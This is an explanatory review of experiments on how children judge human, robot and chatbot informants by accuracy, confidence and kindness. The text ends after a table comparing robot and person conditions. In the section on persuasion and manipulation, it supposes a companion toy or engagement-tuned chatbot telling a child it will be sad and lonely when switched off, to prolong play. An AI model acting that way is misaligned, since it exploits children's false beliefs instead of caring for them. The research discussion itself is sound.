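# How children decide whether to trust AI companions, and what makes that trust exploitable

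## What it means for a child to trust a machine

Children learn much of what they know from what others tell them. No child can work out alone how a brain functions or what lives in a distant country, and because some sources are better than others, children have to learn whom to believe. The psychologists Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman, writing in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), point out that for most of history children learned this by judging the people around them. Now they also have smart speakers and chatbots to judge.

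In 2025 Kim Astor of Uppsala University in Sweden and colleagues had seventy children, half aged six and half aged eight, choose between ChatGPT and their mother or father. A blog post, SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026), describes the set-up. The parent waited by a phone in a nearby room, while ChatGPT spoke from an iPad in a lively voice. Each child got 21 questions and chose only one source, the parent or ChatGPT, to answer each question. Some questions were about facts, such as the distance to the moon, and some were about the child's own life, such as her first word. The rest were about reading other people, such as what to make of somebody who often stares at you in silence. Both age groups picked ChatGPT for about five in seven of the questions about reading other people, but mostly chose the parent for questions about their own lives.

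### Believing and confiding

Psychologists call any source that gives a child information an *informant*, whether it is a mother or an iPad. *Epistemic trust* is willingness to accept what an informant says as true. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* gives the example of a person who points at a flower and calls it a "sobralia". The listener learns a new word only if she thinks the speaker is competent and honest. *Social trust* is willingness to rely on an informant as a friend or confidant, for example by telling it a secret. Children often have one kind of trust in an informant without the other. A child may believe everything her teacher says about volcanoes but tell her secrets to a friend who knows nothing about them.

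*Honest machines* (2024), by a group of psychologists and engineers in Vienna, ties a child's social trust to *benevolence*, the good intentions towards her that she perceives in an informant. *Warmth* is friendly, caring or emotionally responsive behaviour, whether or not it is well meant. It is a fair if imperfect sign of benevolence in people, but a machine's warmth is chosen by its designers. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) treated warmth as such a choice when they had 284 young people aged 11 to 15, and their parents, read two matched chatbot transcripts to see how conversational style affects the reader.

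When asked whether the AI could make mistakes, one of the six-year-olds in Uppsala replied, "Yes, he just lied." Lying would require ChatGPT to know the truth and choose to say something else. *Perceived agency* is the belief that a machine thinks, chooses and acts for itself. *Anthropomorphism* is the wider habit of attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. *Honest machines* separates agency from the capacity to feel, because people blame an agent they think can plan and empathise with one they think can feel. A child who believes her toy gets lonely is therefore open to a different kind of appeal from a child who believes it knows everything.

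An *AI companion* is a chatbot, toy or robot that a company offers, or a child uses, as a friend or confidant. An *assistant* is for tasks and information. *Talking to machines* (2026), from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, makes the same distinction, with Character.AI as an example of a companion and ChatGPT as an example of an assistant. It adds that the distinction is blurring, since both now offer memory, personalisation and human-like conversation. In the eSafety Commissioner's survey, 78% of Australians aged 10 to 17 reported using assistants and 8% reported using companions. But a child who tells ChatGPT her troubles every night is using it as a companion, whatever the company calls it. If she grows attached to it, she has a *parasocial relationship*, a one-sided emotional bond with a character or device.

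*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable a source is on the question at hand, and *overtrust* exceeds it. A source's reliability depends on the question. ChatGPT is a good source on the distance to the moon but useless on a child's first word, so the Uppsala children who took the question about the first word to a parent were well calibrated. Their choices about the silent starer are harder to judge, because the answer depends on who is staring and what happened at break time. Without a right answer, nobody can say how reliable either source was.

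### The two-informant experiment

*Selective trust* means believing or consulting one informant rather than another on the basis of some cue, such as past accuracy. Researchers have measured it in much the same way since the early 2000s, and Pasquini (2007) cited three earlier studies that paired an accurate informant with an inaccurate one. Later papers treat Koenig and Harris (2005) as the classic version. In *Choosing your informant*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) describe how children aged three and four watched a film in which one stranger named three familiar objects correctly and another named them incorrectly. The strangers then disagreed about the names of objects that the children did not know.

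Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, report the wording of a short version for five-year-olds, which ran as follows.

1. Two women on a screen name things that the child knows. One calls a car a car and a dog a dog. The other calls the car a "ball" and the dog an "apple".
2. Two strange objects appear, one under each woman. Each woman looks at both objects, points to her own and says: "This is the 'Toma'."
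3. The experimenter checks that the child remembers who said what. Children who don't remember drop out of the analysis.
4. The experimenter asks: "Which one is the 'Toma'?" If the child chooses, the experimenter asks why.

Step 4 is an *endorse question*, used to find out whose answer the child accepts. Many studies also include an *ask question*, used to find out whom the child wants to ask before either informant has said anything about the new object. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2021) note in *Development of strategic social information seeking* that tasks may use either question alone or both. The Uppsala study used only an ask question. Its children never heard the two sources disagree, so their choices show where they went for an answer but not how firmly they believed it.

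Neither question measures social trust, so researchers also ask others, such as which informant the child would tell a secret to or have as a friend. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* reports on an experiment in which children answered such questions right after comparing a robot with a person.

Experimenters can't learn much about a child from a single choice, because a child who guesses will pick the accurate informant about half the time. So they repeat the test with new objects. With four rounds, the two-way choices can come out in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways, all equally likely if the child is only guessing.

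| Times the child picks the accurate informant | Ways it can happen | Probability if the child is guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6% |
| 1 | 4 | 25% |
| 2 | 6 | 38% |
| 3 | 4 | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 6% |

Children who guess will therefore average two out of four, but nearly a third of them will score three or four. This is why researchers compare a group's average with two and seldom draw conclusions from one child's score.

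An average preference can be small even when it is statistically reliable. In one condition of *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, 48 preschoolers sided with the more confident of two speakers in an average of 2.35 trials out of four, where guessing would give an average of two. Guessing would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so the preference is probably real. But the average could reflect a slight preference in every child or a strong preference in a few. If eight of the children had followed the confident speaker every time and the other forty had guessed, the expected average would have been 2.33, and the claim that children trust confident speakers would have been true of only one child in six.

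Researchers also disagree about what children are thinking when they trust an accurate informant. Blakey and colleagues argue that the standard design cannot show that children understand why accuracy matters, because they may only have learned to go with whoever has been right. Schütte and colleagues tested another possibility, that children pay more attention to the accurate speaker and so learn more from her. They reversed the usual order, so that five-year-olds heard the conflicting names before finding out which woman was reliable. Of the 37 children who then chose one object, 29 chose the reliable woman's, and 16 of those 29 gave her reliability as the reason. This result is hard to explain by attention alone, but the children may still have been following a learned rule of thumb that they could put into words.

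Children may also endorse a claim they don't believe, perhaps out of politeness. *The Quest for Truth* reports that among children who had tested an experimenter's surprising claim and found it false, between 29% and 43% still endorsed it, depending on the experimenter.

### One informant alone

A forced choice also can't distinguish distrust of one informant from a slight preference for another, which matters a great deal for machines. Two children could get identical scores by picking the accurate informant four times out of four, but for different reasons. One thinks the inaccurate informant is talking nonsense. The other would believe anybody, but she can't accept two names for one object, so she chooses the speaker with the slightly better record.

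Researchers can distinguish a sceptical child from a credulous one by removing the accurate informant. In this single-informant variant, a speaker who has been wrong before gives the child new information, and nobody is there to contradict it. A sceptical child should hesitate, while a credulous child will accept it. *In the absence of conflicting testimony young children trust inaccurate informants* compared the situations with and without an accurate informant in 182 children aged three and four, and found that they trusted the inaccurate speaker when nobody contradicted the information.

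*Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* reports an experiment in which three-year-olds looked for a hidden sticker. An experimenter either told them it was in a place where it wasn't, or silently put an arrow on the empty place. At first every child searched in the wrong spot. The children who saw the arrow soon learned to look in the other place, while those who heard the false claim kept going where the experimenter sent them. So young children seem to trust what people say more than they trust misleading signs in general.

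A child alone in a bedroom with a talking toy is in the single-informant situation, where nobody else is naming objects. If four-year-olds in an experiment prefer an accurate person to an inaccurate robot, that is good evidence that they can tell the two apart, but much weaker evidence that they would doubt the robot if it were the only one talking.

### Four kinds of machine

Studies of "children and AI" cover machines that have little in common. A *scripted robot* plays lines and gestures that a researcher has programmed. Every child sees the same performance, and the researcher decides when the robot is wrong, which makes it the closest match to the films of two strangers. Some studies use no working machine. *The Minds That Matter*, for example, showed children pictures of humanoid robots and described them as having a "mind", a "heart" or a "body".

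Other robots have a hidden human operator, a setup researchers call the Wizard of Oz method. The child thinks the robot is acting on its own, while the operator listens and picks its replies. The robot then seems to understand speech about as well as a person does, so an old study of this kind may be a better guide to today's chatbots than to the robots of its own time. But it offers little evidence of how children cope when a real machine misunderstands them.

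*Voice assistants* such as Alexa and Siri mostly give short spoken answers to questions and commands. Children often know them from home. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, the experimenter showed each child photographs of three assistants over Zoom and continued with the one the child knew best. The results of such a study reflect the reputation the assistant already has with the child, and perhaps not how the child would treat a device that had just made a mistake in front of them.

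A *generative chatbot* writes a new reply each time. It can talk about anything, remember the child's name and dog, and give two children different answers to the same question. A machine's voice does not show which kind it is. The ChatGPT in Uppsala, for example, sounded like a voice assistant but was a generative chatbot.

The main reason for caution in applying results from robot experiments to chatbots is that chatbots make different kinds of errors. An experimenter makes a robot look incompetent by having it call a ball a "dog", an error that a three-year-old can catch. A chatbot names both correctly. Its errors are often about things the child cannot check, and as Girouard and Gelman observe, it still sounds official and confident when it makes them. A child could track past accuracy perfectly, which counts as success in the experiments, and still conclude that the chatbot is highly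 accurate.

Results on warmth also generalize poorly to companion apps, because a scripted robot is equally friendly to everyone for ten minutes, while an app can adjust to one child over months. Even the Uppsala chatbot, which knew each child's name and interests, had instructions not to ask the follow-up questions a friend would normally ask.

### Persuasion, error and manipulation

*Manipulation* is influence that exploits a person's weak points or false beliefs instead of giving reasons the person could assess. If a toy tells a child at bedtime that it is late and there is school tomorrow, it is persuading her honestly, because she can check both claims and see why they matter. If it says that it will be sad and lonely when she switches it off, it is manipulating her, because it relies on her false belief that it can be lonely. If it tells her by mistake that whales are fish, it has misinformed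 her but not manipulated her, because it has not exploited a weakness to get her to do something.

The definition does not require anyone to intend the effect. SmarterArticles notes that companies tune commercial chatbots to be engaging. A chatbot tuned this way could produce sad goodbyes that no employee wrote. A child's belief that her toy has feelings may start as an innocent mistake. It becomes manipulation if the manufacturer notices the mistake and exploits it by keeping the toy's line about being lonely to prolong play.

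Age also matters, because a six-year-old may not be able to assess a reason that a fifteen-year-old can. Privacy is one example. Girouard and Gelman found that until about age 11, children judging whether it was acceptable to track another person's belongings considered almost only the benefits. An eight-year-old may not be able to picture the risks of sharing a secret with a toy that prompts her to do so.

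This leaves three questions. First, which cues do children use at different ages to decide whom to believe and whom to confide in? Second, who can fake or exploit those cues? A confident tone and a friendly voice cost a manufacturer very little, and a good record on easy questions costs hardly more. Third, what protects children? Possible protections include their own growing scepticism, a parent in the room, a machine that identifies itself as one, and rules about what companies may build.

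## Experiments with people: accuracy, confidence and kindness

Most of what psychologists know about how children choose whom to believe comes from experiments with human informants, usually strangers on film. The three most studied cues are whether a person has been right before, how sure she sounds, and whether she seems kind. Three-year-olds respond to all three. Over the next two or three years, children change which cue they follow when the cues conflict.

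### A record of being right

In one of the earliest two-informant experiments, Koenig, Clément and Harris (*Trust in Testimony*, 2004) found that children aged three and four could, as a group, say which informant had named things correctly. But only the children who consistently identified the accurate or the inaccurate informant across two tasks then preferred the accurate one's new words, while the rest accepted words from either.

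A year later Koenig and Harris published three more experiments, with 119 preschoolers, as *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (2005). Four-year-olds expected the accurate speaker to stay accurate, chose to ask her, and believed her answers. Three-year-olds did not do this when the other speaker was inaccurate, but they too preferred the accurate speaker when the other one admitted that she didn't know what things were called.

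Koenig and Harris suggested that a woman who calls a brush a plate may puzzle three-year-olds, because they usually understand that a person can lack knowledge but not that a person can believe something false. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) tested this explanation in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* with 41 children aged three and four. Each child opened a crayon box, found birthday candles inside, and said what a friend who had never seen the box would expect to find. Eighteen children got every question of this kind wrong, but they still favoured the accurate informant more often than chance as long as she had made no mistakes. So the explanation looks wrong, or at least incomplete.

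Simpler changes to the procedure may have helped the three-year-olds. The experimenter called each woman by the colour of her shirt, kept her in the same seat, and had her name four familiar objects instead of three. With these changes, three-year-olds did prefer an accurate informant to an inaccurate one, though less strongly than four-year-olds.

Pasquini and colleagues also varied how often each woman was right. The table shows the percentage of trials on which children accepted the name that the more accurate woman gave a new object. Guessing would give 50%.

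| Accuracy of the two informants | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% | 50% | 80% |

These pairings distinguish three rules a child might follow. A child who trusts anyone who has ever been right should be unable to choose in the second row, where both women have been right at least once. A child who distrusts anyone who has ever been wrong should be unable to choose in the third row, where both have made mistakes. A child who keeps a rough count should be able to tell whom to trust in all three rows. The three-year-olds failed only in the third row, as they would if they followed the second rule, and some of them complained to the experimenter that neither woman was very good.

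The four-year-olds seemed to be counting, but they could have done as well by trusting people who are always right and distrusting people who are always wrong. In a second experiment, with 52 children in the analysis, Pasquini and colleagues paired a woman who was right 75% of the time with one who was right 25% of the time, so neither rule applied. Four-year-olds still accepted the more accurate woman's names, though they showed no preference about whom to ask. Three-year-olds accepted names from both about equally.

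Children judge how reliable a person is separately for different skills. According to a review by Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), children from age three who have met one person good at naming toys and another good at fixing them go to the first for a name and the second for a repair. Their judgement can also last after the informant has gone. Schütte and colleagues showed their five-year-olds the two disputed objects again on a sheet of paper, with neither woman in view. Of the 40 who chose one object, 31 chose the one the reliable woman had named.

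Researchers still disagree about how early children begin to learn selectively from others. *How Children Learn From Others* (Sobel and Finiasz, 2020) reviewed 63 papers on word learning, with 6,525 participants, and found that even the youngest samples seemed able to do so. Children improved more with age at reflective judgments, such as recognising that someone who names things well is a good person to ask. Individual studies of two-year-olds conflict. One that Sobel and Finiasz cite found that two-year-olds learned new names equally well from accurate, inaccurate and ignorant speakers, while three others found them selective.

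Some of the disagreement may come from method, since children perhaps find it harder to contradict a live adult than a puppet or a photograph. But even three- and four-year-olds don't always trust a person less for having been wrong before. In *Living in a digital ecology*, children of that age trusted human informants in general, including those who had been inaccurate.

It is also unclear whether some children are generally more discerning than others. *Savvy or haphazard?* gave 176 children aged three to six separate tests of whether they used past accuracy, confidence, and whether a person had seen the thing she was talking about. Children who did well on one test mostly did no better on the others. These may be separate skills, but short tests would produce much the same result even if they were not. Suppose children's true chances of picking the better informant average 70%, with a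 standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Two four-trial tests of the same preference would then correlate at only about 0.3, because most of the variation in scores would be due to luck.

### A confident manner

Children respond to signs of certainty from an early age. In *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, Birch, Severson and Baimel (2020) cite studies in which two-year-olds copied a person who looked sure of herself rather than one who looked uncertain, and four-year-olds distinguished "know" from "think" or "guess". Jaswal and Malone (2007) found that three-year-olds were less willing to accept a surprising name for an object when the speaker introduced it with "I think".

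The most important test of misplaced trust is how children respond when a confident person keeps getting things wrong. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, by Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch, tested this with 96 children aged four and five. Half saw only that one woman sounded sure and the other hesitant, and they slightly favoured the sure one. The other 48 first watched the confident woman give wrong answers about four familiar animals while the hesitant woman gave right ones. For example, the confident woman raised a finger, said "Oh, I know!" and announced that whales live in the ground. The hesitant woman shrugged, looked puzzled and guessed that whales live in the water. The two women then disagreed, in the same manner as before, about animals that few children know, such as the lanternfish.

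Given this record, the children sided with the confident woman on an average of 1.62 trials out of four, below the two expected from guessing. The result depended mostly on age. Children between four years one month and five years one month sided with her 49% of the time, about what guessing would give. Children between five years two months and five years eleven months still did so 32% of the time, even though she had told them that whales live in the ground. The fitted trend starts above two trials among the youngest children and falls by 0.08 trials with every month of age, reaching 1.74 at exactly five years, so it must cross two at about four years nine months. A record of error therefore starts to outweigh a confident manner shortly before the fifth birthday, and the evidence for this becomes solid a few months after it.

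The younger children hadn't just forgotten who was right. Thirteen of the 48 children failed a memory question afterwards, eight in the younger half and five in the older, and the link with age got slightly stronger when the researchers left those thirteen out. Four-year-olds may not yet know that a track record is a better guide than confidence, or they may know it but find it hard to resist a person who sounds so sure. The experiment can't show which is true, but telling a child to check the record would help more in the first case.

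The same experiment suggests that these effects are modest. The researchers had two sets of answers about the unfamiliar animals and varied which woman gave which set. The children liked one set better, which the researchers had not planned, and that preference predicted their choices more strongly than whether they had seen the women's records.

It is easier to know that a confident person can be wrong than to work out whether her confidence is a sign that she is right. Psychologists call a person well *calibrated* if she is sure when she is right and hesitant when she might be wrong. This is the speaker's counterpart of calibrated trust in a listener. Birch and colleagues describe an experiment by Tenney and colleagues (2011) in which adults and children aged five and six heard two witnesses say who had broken a window. The witnesses named different culprits, each with complete confidence.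 Both also said they knew the weather had been sunny. One said she knew the ball was red, while the other said it was maybe blue.

At first, both children and adults tended to believe the witness who was sure about everything. The participants then learned that the weather had been sunny but the ball was white, so each witness had been right about one thing and wrong about the other. Adults switched to the witness who had hesitated over the ball, because her doubt had been justified. The five- and six-year-olds stayed with the one who had been sure throughout. Adults who had to do another mental task at the same time answered much as the children did, so the difference is partly due to mental effort and not only to understanding.

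Birch and colleagues used an easier task and found that younger children had some sensitivity to whether confidence was justified. In their first experiment, 502 children aged three to twelve watched two women say what was in four covered boxes, one sounding certain and the other unsure. Some children saw both women look inside first, so certainty was reasonable. Others saw that neither woman had looked, and learned that both were wrong. Next, both women confidently named strange animals they could see.

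Children aged five and six preferred the woman who had earlier been certain on 57% of trials if she had looked in the boxes, and 48% if she hadn't. At three and four the figures were 53% and 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among children seven and older they were 55% and 51%. These differences are small given how obvious the fault was. Whether she had looked had a larger effect on which woman the children said was smarter, and by that measure they began to hold her unearned certainty against her at about 4.8 years.

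Preschoolers also readily excuse unearned confidence. In an early version of the experiment, before the researchers began announcing that both women had guessed wrong, children invented reasons why the confident one might know after all, such as "She must have peeked inside before".

When two women both sounded certain but only one had looked, 84 children aged four to eight chose to learn from the one who had looked in 58% of trials. The four-year-olds alone also chose her more often than chance. When both women sounded hesitant, even seven- and eight-year-olds ignored whose hesitation was justified. Children learn to trust a person less for bluffing some years before they learn to trust her more for admitting, with good reason, that she isn't sure.

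In a related experiment by Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil, which Birch and colleagues also describe, two informants answered the question of how many leaves there are on all the trees in the world. One gave a fifteen-digit figure, and the other said that nobody could answer precisely. Among children aged five to ten, only those over nine picked the second as the better expert, although even the youngest seemed to understand that the number would be very hard to find out. For most of primary school, children can mistake a precise answer for expertise even when the question is impossible to answer precisely.

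Children don't seem to hold earlier hesitation against a person who now sounds confident. *Do children interpret informants' confidence as person-specific or situational?* studied 51 children aged four and five, some of whom met one informant who went from hesitant to confident and another who did the reverse. Children of this age mostly treat confidence as specific to the situation and judge speakers by how they sound now. This is sensible with people, who know more about some things than others, but it means children judge an informant afresh each time her tone changes.

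Older children can use confidence to weigh two people's opinions as well as to choose between them. PsyPost's *Children begin weighing confidence in others' opinions by age 8, study suggests* reports on a study in which children could settle on a number between two people's estimates, such as six dots when one person said four and the other said eight. By about age eight, they took account of how sure each person was. Baer, one of the researchers, cautioned that real disagreements seldom have such an obvious middle, and that children would also have to allow for someone known to be overconfident.

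### Kindness and familiarity

Children prefer kind informants before they understand that an unkind one might deceive them. Mascaro and Sperber (2009) found that three-year-olds already believed a benevolent speaker over a malevolent one. But children were about four before they could work out that a speaker described as a liar was saying something false, and their ability to cope with a speaker who intended to deceive them kept improving until about six. A three-year-old who avoids the mean speaker may therefore just like the nice one better and not know that mean people sometimes lie.

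Children's liking for a person also affects how knowledgeable they think that person is. Hermes and colleagues note that young children expect nice people to be smart and knowledgeable people to be nice. In *When do children trust the expert?* (Landrum, Mills and Johnston, 2013), preschoolers who had to choose between a mean expert and a nice person with no expertise often sided with the nice one, and even credited him with knowing more about the expert's own subject.

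The most systematic evidence comes from *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2019), which reports three meta-analyses covering 88 experiments from 51 studies of children aged three to six. When the people giving information differed only in knowledge, children preferred the more knowledgeable one, and when they differed only in social traits, children preferred the one with positive traits. Both effects were medium to large. When the better-informed person had a negative social trait, three-year-olds showed no reliable preference, but children aged four to six consistently trusted the better-informed person.

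Blakey and colleagues interpret their result as showing that three-year-olds weigh both kinds of cue equally. They may be right, but the same average could also result from some children following knowledge and others following kindness.

The meta-analysis's result for four- to six-year-olds is harder to reconcile with the finding that preschoolers believed a nice person who knew nothing over a mean expert. One reason may be that "social characteristics" include much besides kindness, such as a foreign accent, which is a much weaker reason to avoid somebody than open meanness. Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013) found that children aged four and five followed the more accurate of two speakers whether she had a native or a foreign accent, while three-year-olds did not reliably do so. In a further experiment, 72 four-year-olds put accuracy ahead of accent even when the better speaker was right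 only 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. Another reason may be that children in these accuracy experiments watch a person get things right, whereas in the expert experiments they only hear that he is an expert. If so, warmth misleads children most when they know of the other person's expertise only by reputation.

Children's actions may also differ from what they say they believe. In *Evaluating and Approaching a Strange Animal*, a zookeeper and a maternal figure gave children information about an animal, really a stuffed toy, hidden in a crate. The younger children said that the zookeeper was right, but they touched the animal more readily when the maternal figure had said something good about it. The older children tended to say that whoever was positive about the animal was right, though expertise also influenced them somewhat. An experimenter who had only asked the children who was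 right would have missed the maternal figure's influence on the younger ones.

Familiarity works in a similar way. Ronfard and Lane (2016) point out that people are not always reliable, so a child has to keep revising her opinion of them. This is presumably hardest with people she already trusts. Corriveau and Harris tested this with 61 children aged three, four and five, using films of the child's own teacher and a teacher she didn't know. At first, all three age groups preferred their own teacher. The children then watched one teacher name four everyday objects correctly and the other get all four wrong. The table shows the share of trials on which children accepted their own teacher's word for a new object, before and after they had seen how accurate she was.

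| Age | Own teacher was always right: before, after | Own teacher was always wrong: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64%, 61% | 66%, 57% |
| 4 | 63%, 93% | 68%, 52% |
| 5 | 71%, 88% | 79%, 15% |

Five-year-olds stopped trusting a teacher they knew after the teacher made four mistakes, while three-year-olds' trust hardly changed. Each result comes from only ten or eleven children, and the drop in trust among four-year-olds was not statistically reliable, but the change by age five is far too large to be due to chance.

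The three-year-olds knew that the objects' names were wrong, since every child in the experiment called a brush a brush, whatever their teacher had called it. But their memory of who had made the mistakes got worse. Right after seeing their own teacher get everything wrong, three-year-olds answered 67% of questions about the two teachers' accuracy correctly. After hearing both women name four new objects, they answered only 27% correctly. They had started to remember the familiar teacher as the accurate one. Four-year-olds fell from 75% to 54%, while five-year-olds stayed at about 90%.

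Children may make more excuses for a familiar person, too. Among the three-year-olds, 40% explained their own teacher's mistakes by saying she was just pretending, while 20% said this of the stranger. The older children showed the same tendency, but the difference across all ages fell just short of statistical significance.

The researchers measured how close the teacher felt to the child only for the three- and four-year-olds, and found that it made no difference. Exposure alone may be enough, but no teacher reported a distant relationship with any child, so there was little variation in closeness to test. Characters that a child knows only from a screen can have some of the same influence. Danovitch and Mills (2014) found that familiar media characters affected four-year-olds' judgements of both information and products.

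### Inferring knowledge and intent

All these cues bear on whether an informant knows the answer and whether the informant wants the child to have it, neither of which the child can see. Shafto, Eaves, Navarro and Perfors (2012) built a mathematical model of a child who tries to work out both at once. The child starts with some idea of how common knowledgeable and well-meaning people are, and of how each sort of person answers. Someone who knows the answer and means well will give it, someone who knows it and means harm may give a false one, and someone who doesn't know it can only guess, whatever their motives. Each time the child can check an answer, she shifts her belief about the informant towards the sorts of people who were most likely to give it. She then uses that belief to decide how much weight to give the informant's next claim.

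A good record is weaker evidence about motives than it seems, as an example with invented numbers (not from Shafto and colleagues) shows. Suppose that an informant has a 50% chance of being knowledgeable and, independently, a 50% chance of being well-meaning. An ignorant informant names an object correctly one time in four. A knowledgeable one names harmless objects correctly whatever her motives, because she has nothing to gain from misnaming a spoon. The probability that an ignorant informant would name four objects in a row correctly is (1/4)⁴ = 1/256.

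| Informant | Chance beforehand | Chance of four right answers | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable, well-meaning | 1/4 | 1 | 256/514 |
| Knowledgeable, ill-meaning | 1/4 | 1 | 256/514 |
| Ignorant, well-meaning | 1/4 | 1/256 | 1/514 |
| Ignorant, ill-meaning | 1/4 | 1/256 | 1/514 |

The last column is the product of the two before it, scaled to add up to one. The first two rows add up to 512/514, so the chance that the informant is knowledgeable is now over 99%. The first and third rows add up to 257/514, so the chance that she is well-meaning is still 50%, as it would be even after forty right answers.

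Now suppose that an ill-meaning informant would gain by lying on the fifth question, and that she always lies when she would gain. The chance of a true answer is the chance that the informant is both knowledgeable and well-meaning, plus a small chance that she is ignorant but guesses correctly, which adds up to just under 50%. A child who had only counted right answers would be almost certain that the fifth answer was true, but would be wrong about half the time.

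Suppose instead that the child can check the fifth answer and finds that it is true. An ill-meaning informant who knew the answer would have lied, so the chance that this one is well-meaning rises from 50% to 99.9%. One honest answer against the informant's own interests is stronger evidence of good will than any number of correct names for objects like spoons.

These sums treat knowledge and good intentions as unrelated, but young children seem to assume that they go together. Suppose the imaginary child still thinks that half of all people are knowledgeable and half are well-meaning, but now expects four out of five knowledgeable people to be well-meaning, and only one in five ignorant people. After the same four correct names, she will raise her estimate of the chance that the informant means well from 50% to about 80%, even though she has learned nothing about the informant's motives.

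## Experiments with robots: whether past accuracy counts

By age four, children who have watched two people name familiar objects usually believe the one who named them correctly. Several research groups have repeated these experiments with a robot in place of one or both people. The robot is usually Nao, a plastic humanoid 58 centimetres tall that speaks scripted lines. Five-year-olds seem to treat a robot's past accuracy much as they treat a person's. Three-year-olds notice a robot's accuracy too, but whether they act on it depends on who the other informant is.

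### Two robots

In *What? That's Not a Chair!* (2019), Geiskkovitch, Thiessen and colleagues sat 17 children aged three to five at a table in their daycare with two identical Nao robots called Casey and Taylor. One robot named a ball, a car, a dog and a plate correctly, and the other named them incorrectly. Each robot then gave the same made-up name, such as "ferber", to a different unfamiliar object, and the experimenter asked the child for the ferber. Children handed over the accurate robot's object 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

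In a harder version, each robot called its object a "gilly", and the experimenter asked for a "cheena". A child who believed the accurate robot should conclude that its object was the gilly and the other robot's object was the cheena. The children chose the other robot's object about 57% of the time, which could easily be guessing. The robots' past accuracy also made no reliable difference to whose tidying-up instructions the children followed. Neither null result means much, because only 17 children took part and the researchers had calculated that they needed 19 to detect even a fairly large effect.

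Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman at the University of Michigan ran two studies of only three-year-olds, published in full in 2020. *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots* (Brink and Wellman, 2018) reports that 102 children in total learned the names of new objects from either a pair of social robots or a pair of inanimate machines. In the robot study, 60 children watched videos of two Nao robots, one accurate and one not. They trusted the accurate robot more, especially if they thought the robots had minds of their own.

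Emma Young, who covered the work for the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, concluded that for this age group "evidence of accuracy alone is not enough". In their own summary, the researchers make the slightly weaker claim that perceived agency adds to the effect of accuracy.

### A robot against a person

Three-year-olds who can tell an accurate robot from an inaccurate one may still not favour an accurate robot over an inaccurate person. *People Do Not Always Know Best* (Baumann, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Canadian children aged three and five. A Nao robot named familiar objects correctly while a person named them wrongly, and the two then gave different names to unfamiliar objects. Five-year-olds learned significantly more from the robot. Three-year-olds accepted the robot's names and the person's equally often.

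An even split like this can come from children who didn't notice who was right, or from children who noticed but weren't swayed. *Do preschoolers trust a competent robot pointer?* (2024) helps decide between these explanations because it asked the same three-year-olds several questions. A robot pointed at a transparent box with a toy inside, while a person pointed at an empty one. Both then pointed at opaque boxes. The children asked the robot for help more often than the person, and correctly said the robot had been the accurate one. But when the two pointed to different boxes, the children followed each equally often.

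So these children knew which informant was better and wanted to consult it, but still didn't accept its answers over a person's. Using only ask questions would have led an experimenter to conclude that three-year-olds put accuracy first, and using only endorse questions, that they ignore it.

*Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) reports much the same pattern across two studies of informants that gesture without speaking. Three-year-olds were sensitive to accuracy but hesitated to endorse a competent robot over an incompetent person. Five-year-olds endorsed the accurate robot even though it showed very little agency.

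In Baumann's experiments the robot was always the accurate informant, so a five-year-old who simply prefers robots would give the same answers as one who tracks accuracy. Stower, Kappas and Sommer, in *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?* (2024), separated these two motives by varying who was reliable. They showed videos of a person and a robot to 111 children aged three to six. Both were reliable for some children, only the person for others, and only the robot for the rest.

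The children generally endorsed whichever informant had been right before, but when both had been right, they leaned towards the robot. Younger children leaned more strongly. According to PsyPost, the older ones increasingly preferred the person, especially when the person was reliable.

### A robot by itself

Other researchers have given each child a single informant. In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant* (Li and Yow, 2024), 120 Singaporean children aged three to five watched a robot or an adult name familiar objects, either correctly or incorrectly. The same informant then offered names for new objects. Children of all ages trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate adult. But younger children trusted an inaccurate robot less than an inaccurate adult, while older children distrusted both about equally.

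The dividing line between younger and older children was the median age, about four years and seven months, according to Neuroscience News' *Kids' Trust in Robots vs Humans*. An earlier conference abstract, Li and Yow's *Do children really have a trust bias?*, also describes 120 children and names the robot as Nao. It reports lower trust in the inaccurate robot for the whole sample and doesn't mention age. Someone who read only that abstract would wrongly conclude that five-year-olds were as lenient towards inaccurate people as younger children were, when they had mostly outgrown this.

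Preschoolers in China showed the same leniency. In *Living in a digital ecology*, 180 children, on average just over four years old, each met a voice assistant, a robot or a person that was either accurate or inaccurate, with about 30 children for each combination. Whether the children trusted the voice assistant or robot depended on its past accuracy, but they trusted the person either way.

Young children may forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a robot's. That would explain both this result and the finding that three-year-olds did not prefer an accurate robot to an inaccurate person, which seem to contradict each other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a three-year-old who hears only one informant has an 80% chance of accepting a new word from an accurate robot or person, 70% from an inaccurate person and 50% from an inaccurate robot. Suppose also that when two informants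 disagree, she chooses between them in proportion to those figures.

| The two informants | How often she picks the first | What experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate robot, inaccurate robot | 80/130 = 62% | Brink and Wellman: three-year-olds preferred the accurate robot |
| Accurate robot, inaccurate person | 80/150 = 53% | Baumann and colleagues: three-year-olds showed no preference |
| Accurate robot, accurate person | 80/160 = 50% | Stower, Kappas and Sommer: children aged three to six leaned towards the robot |

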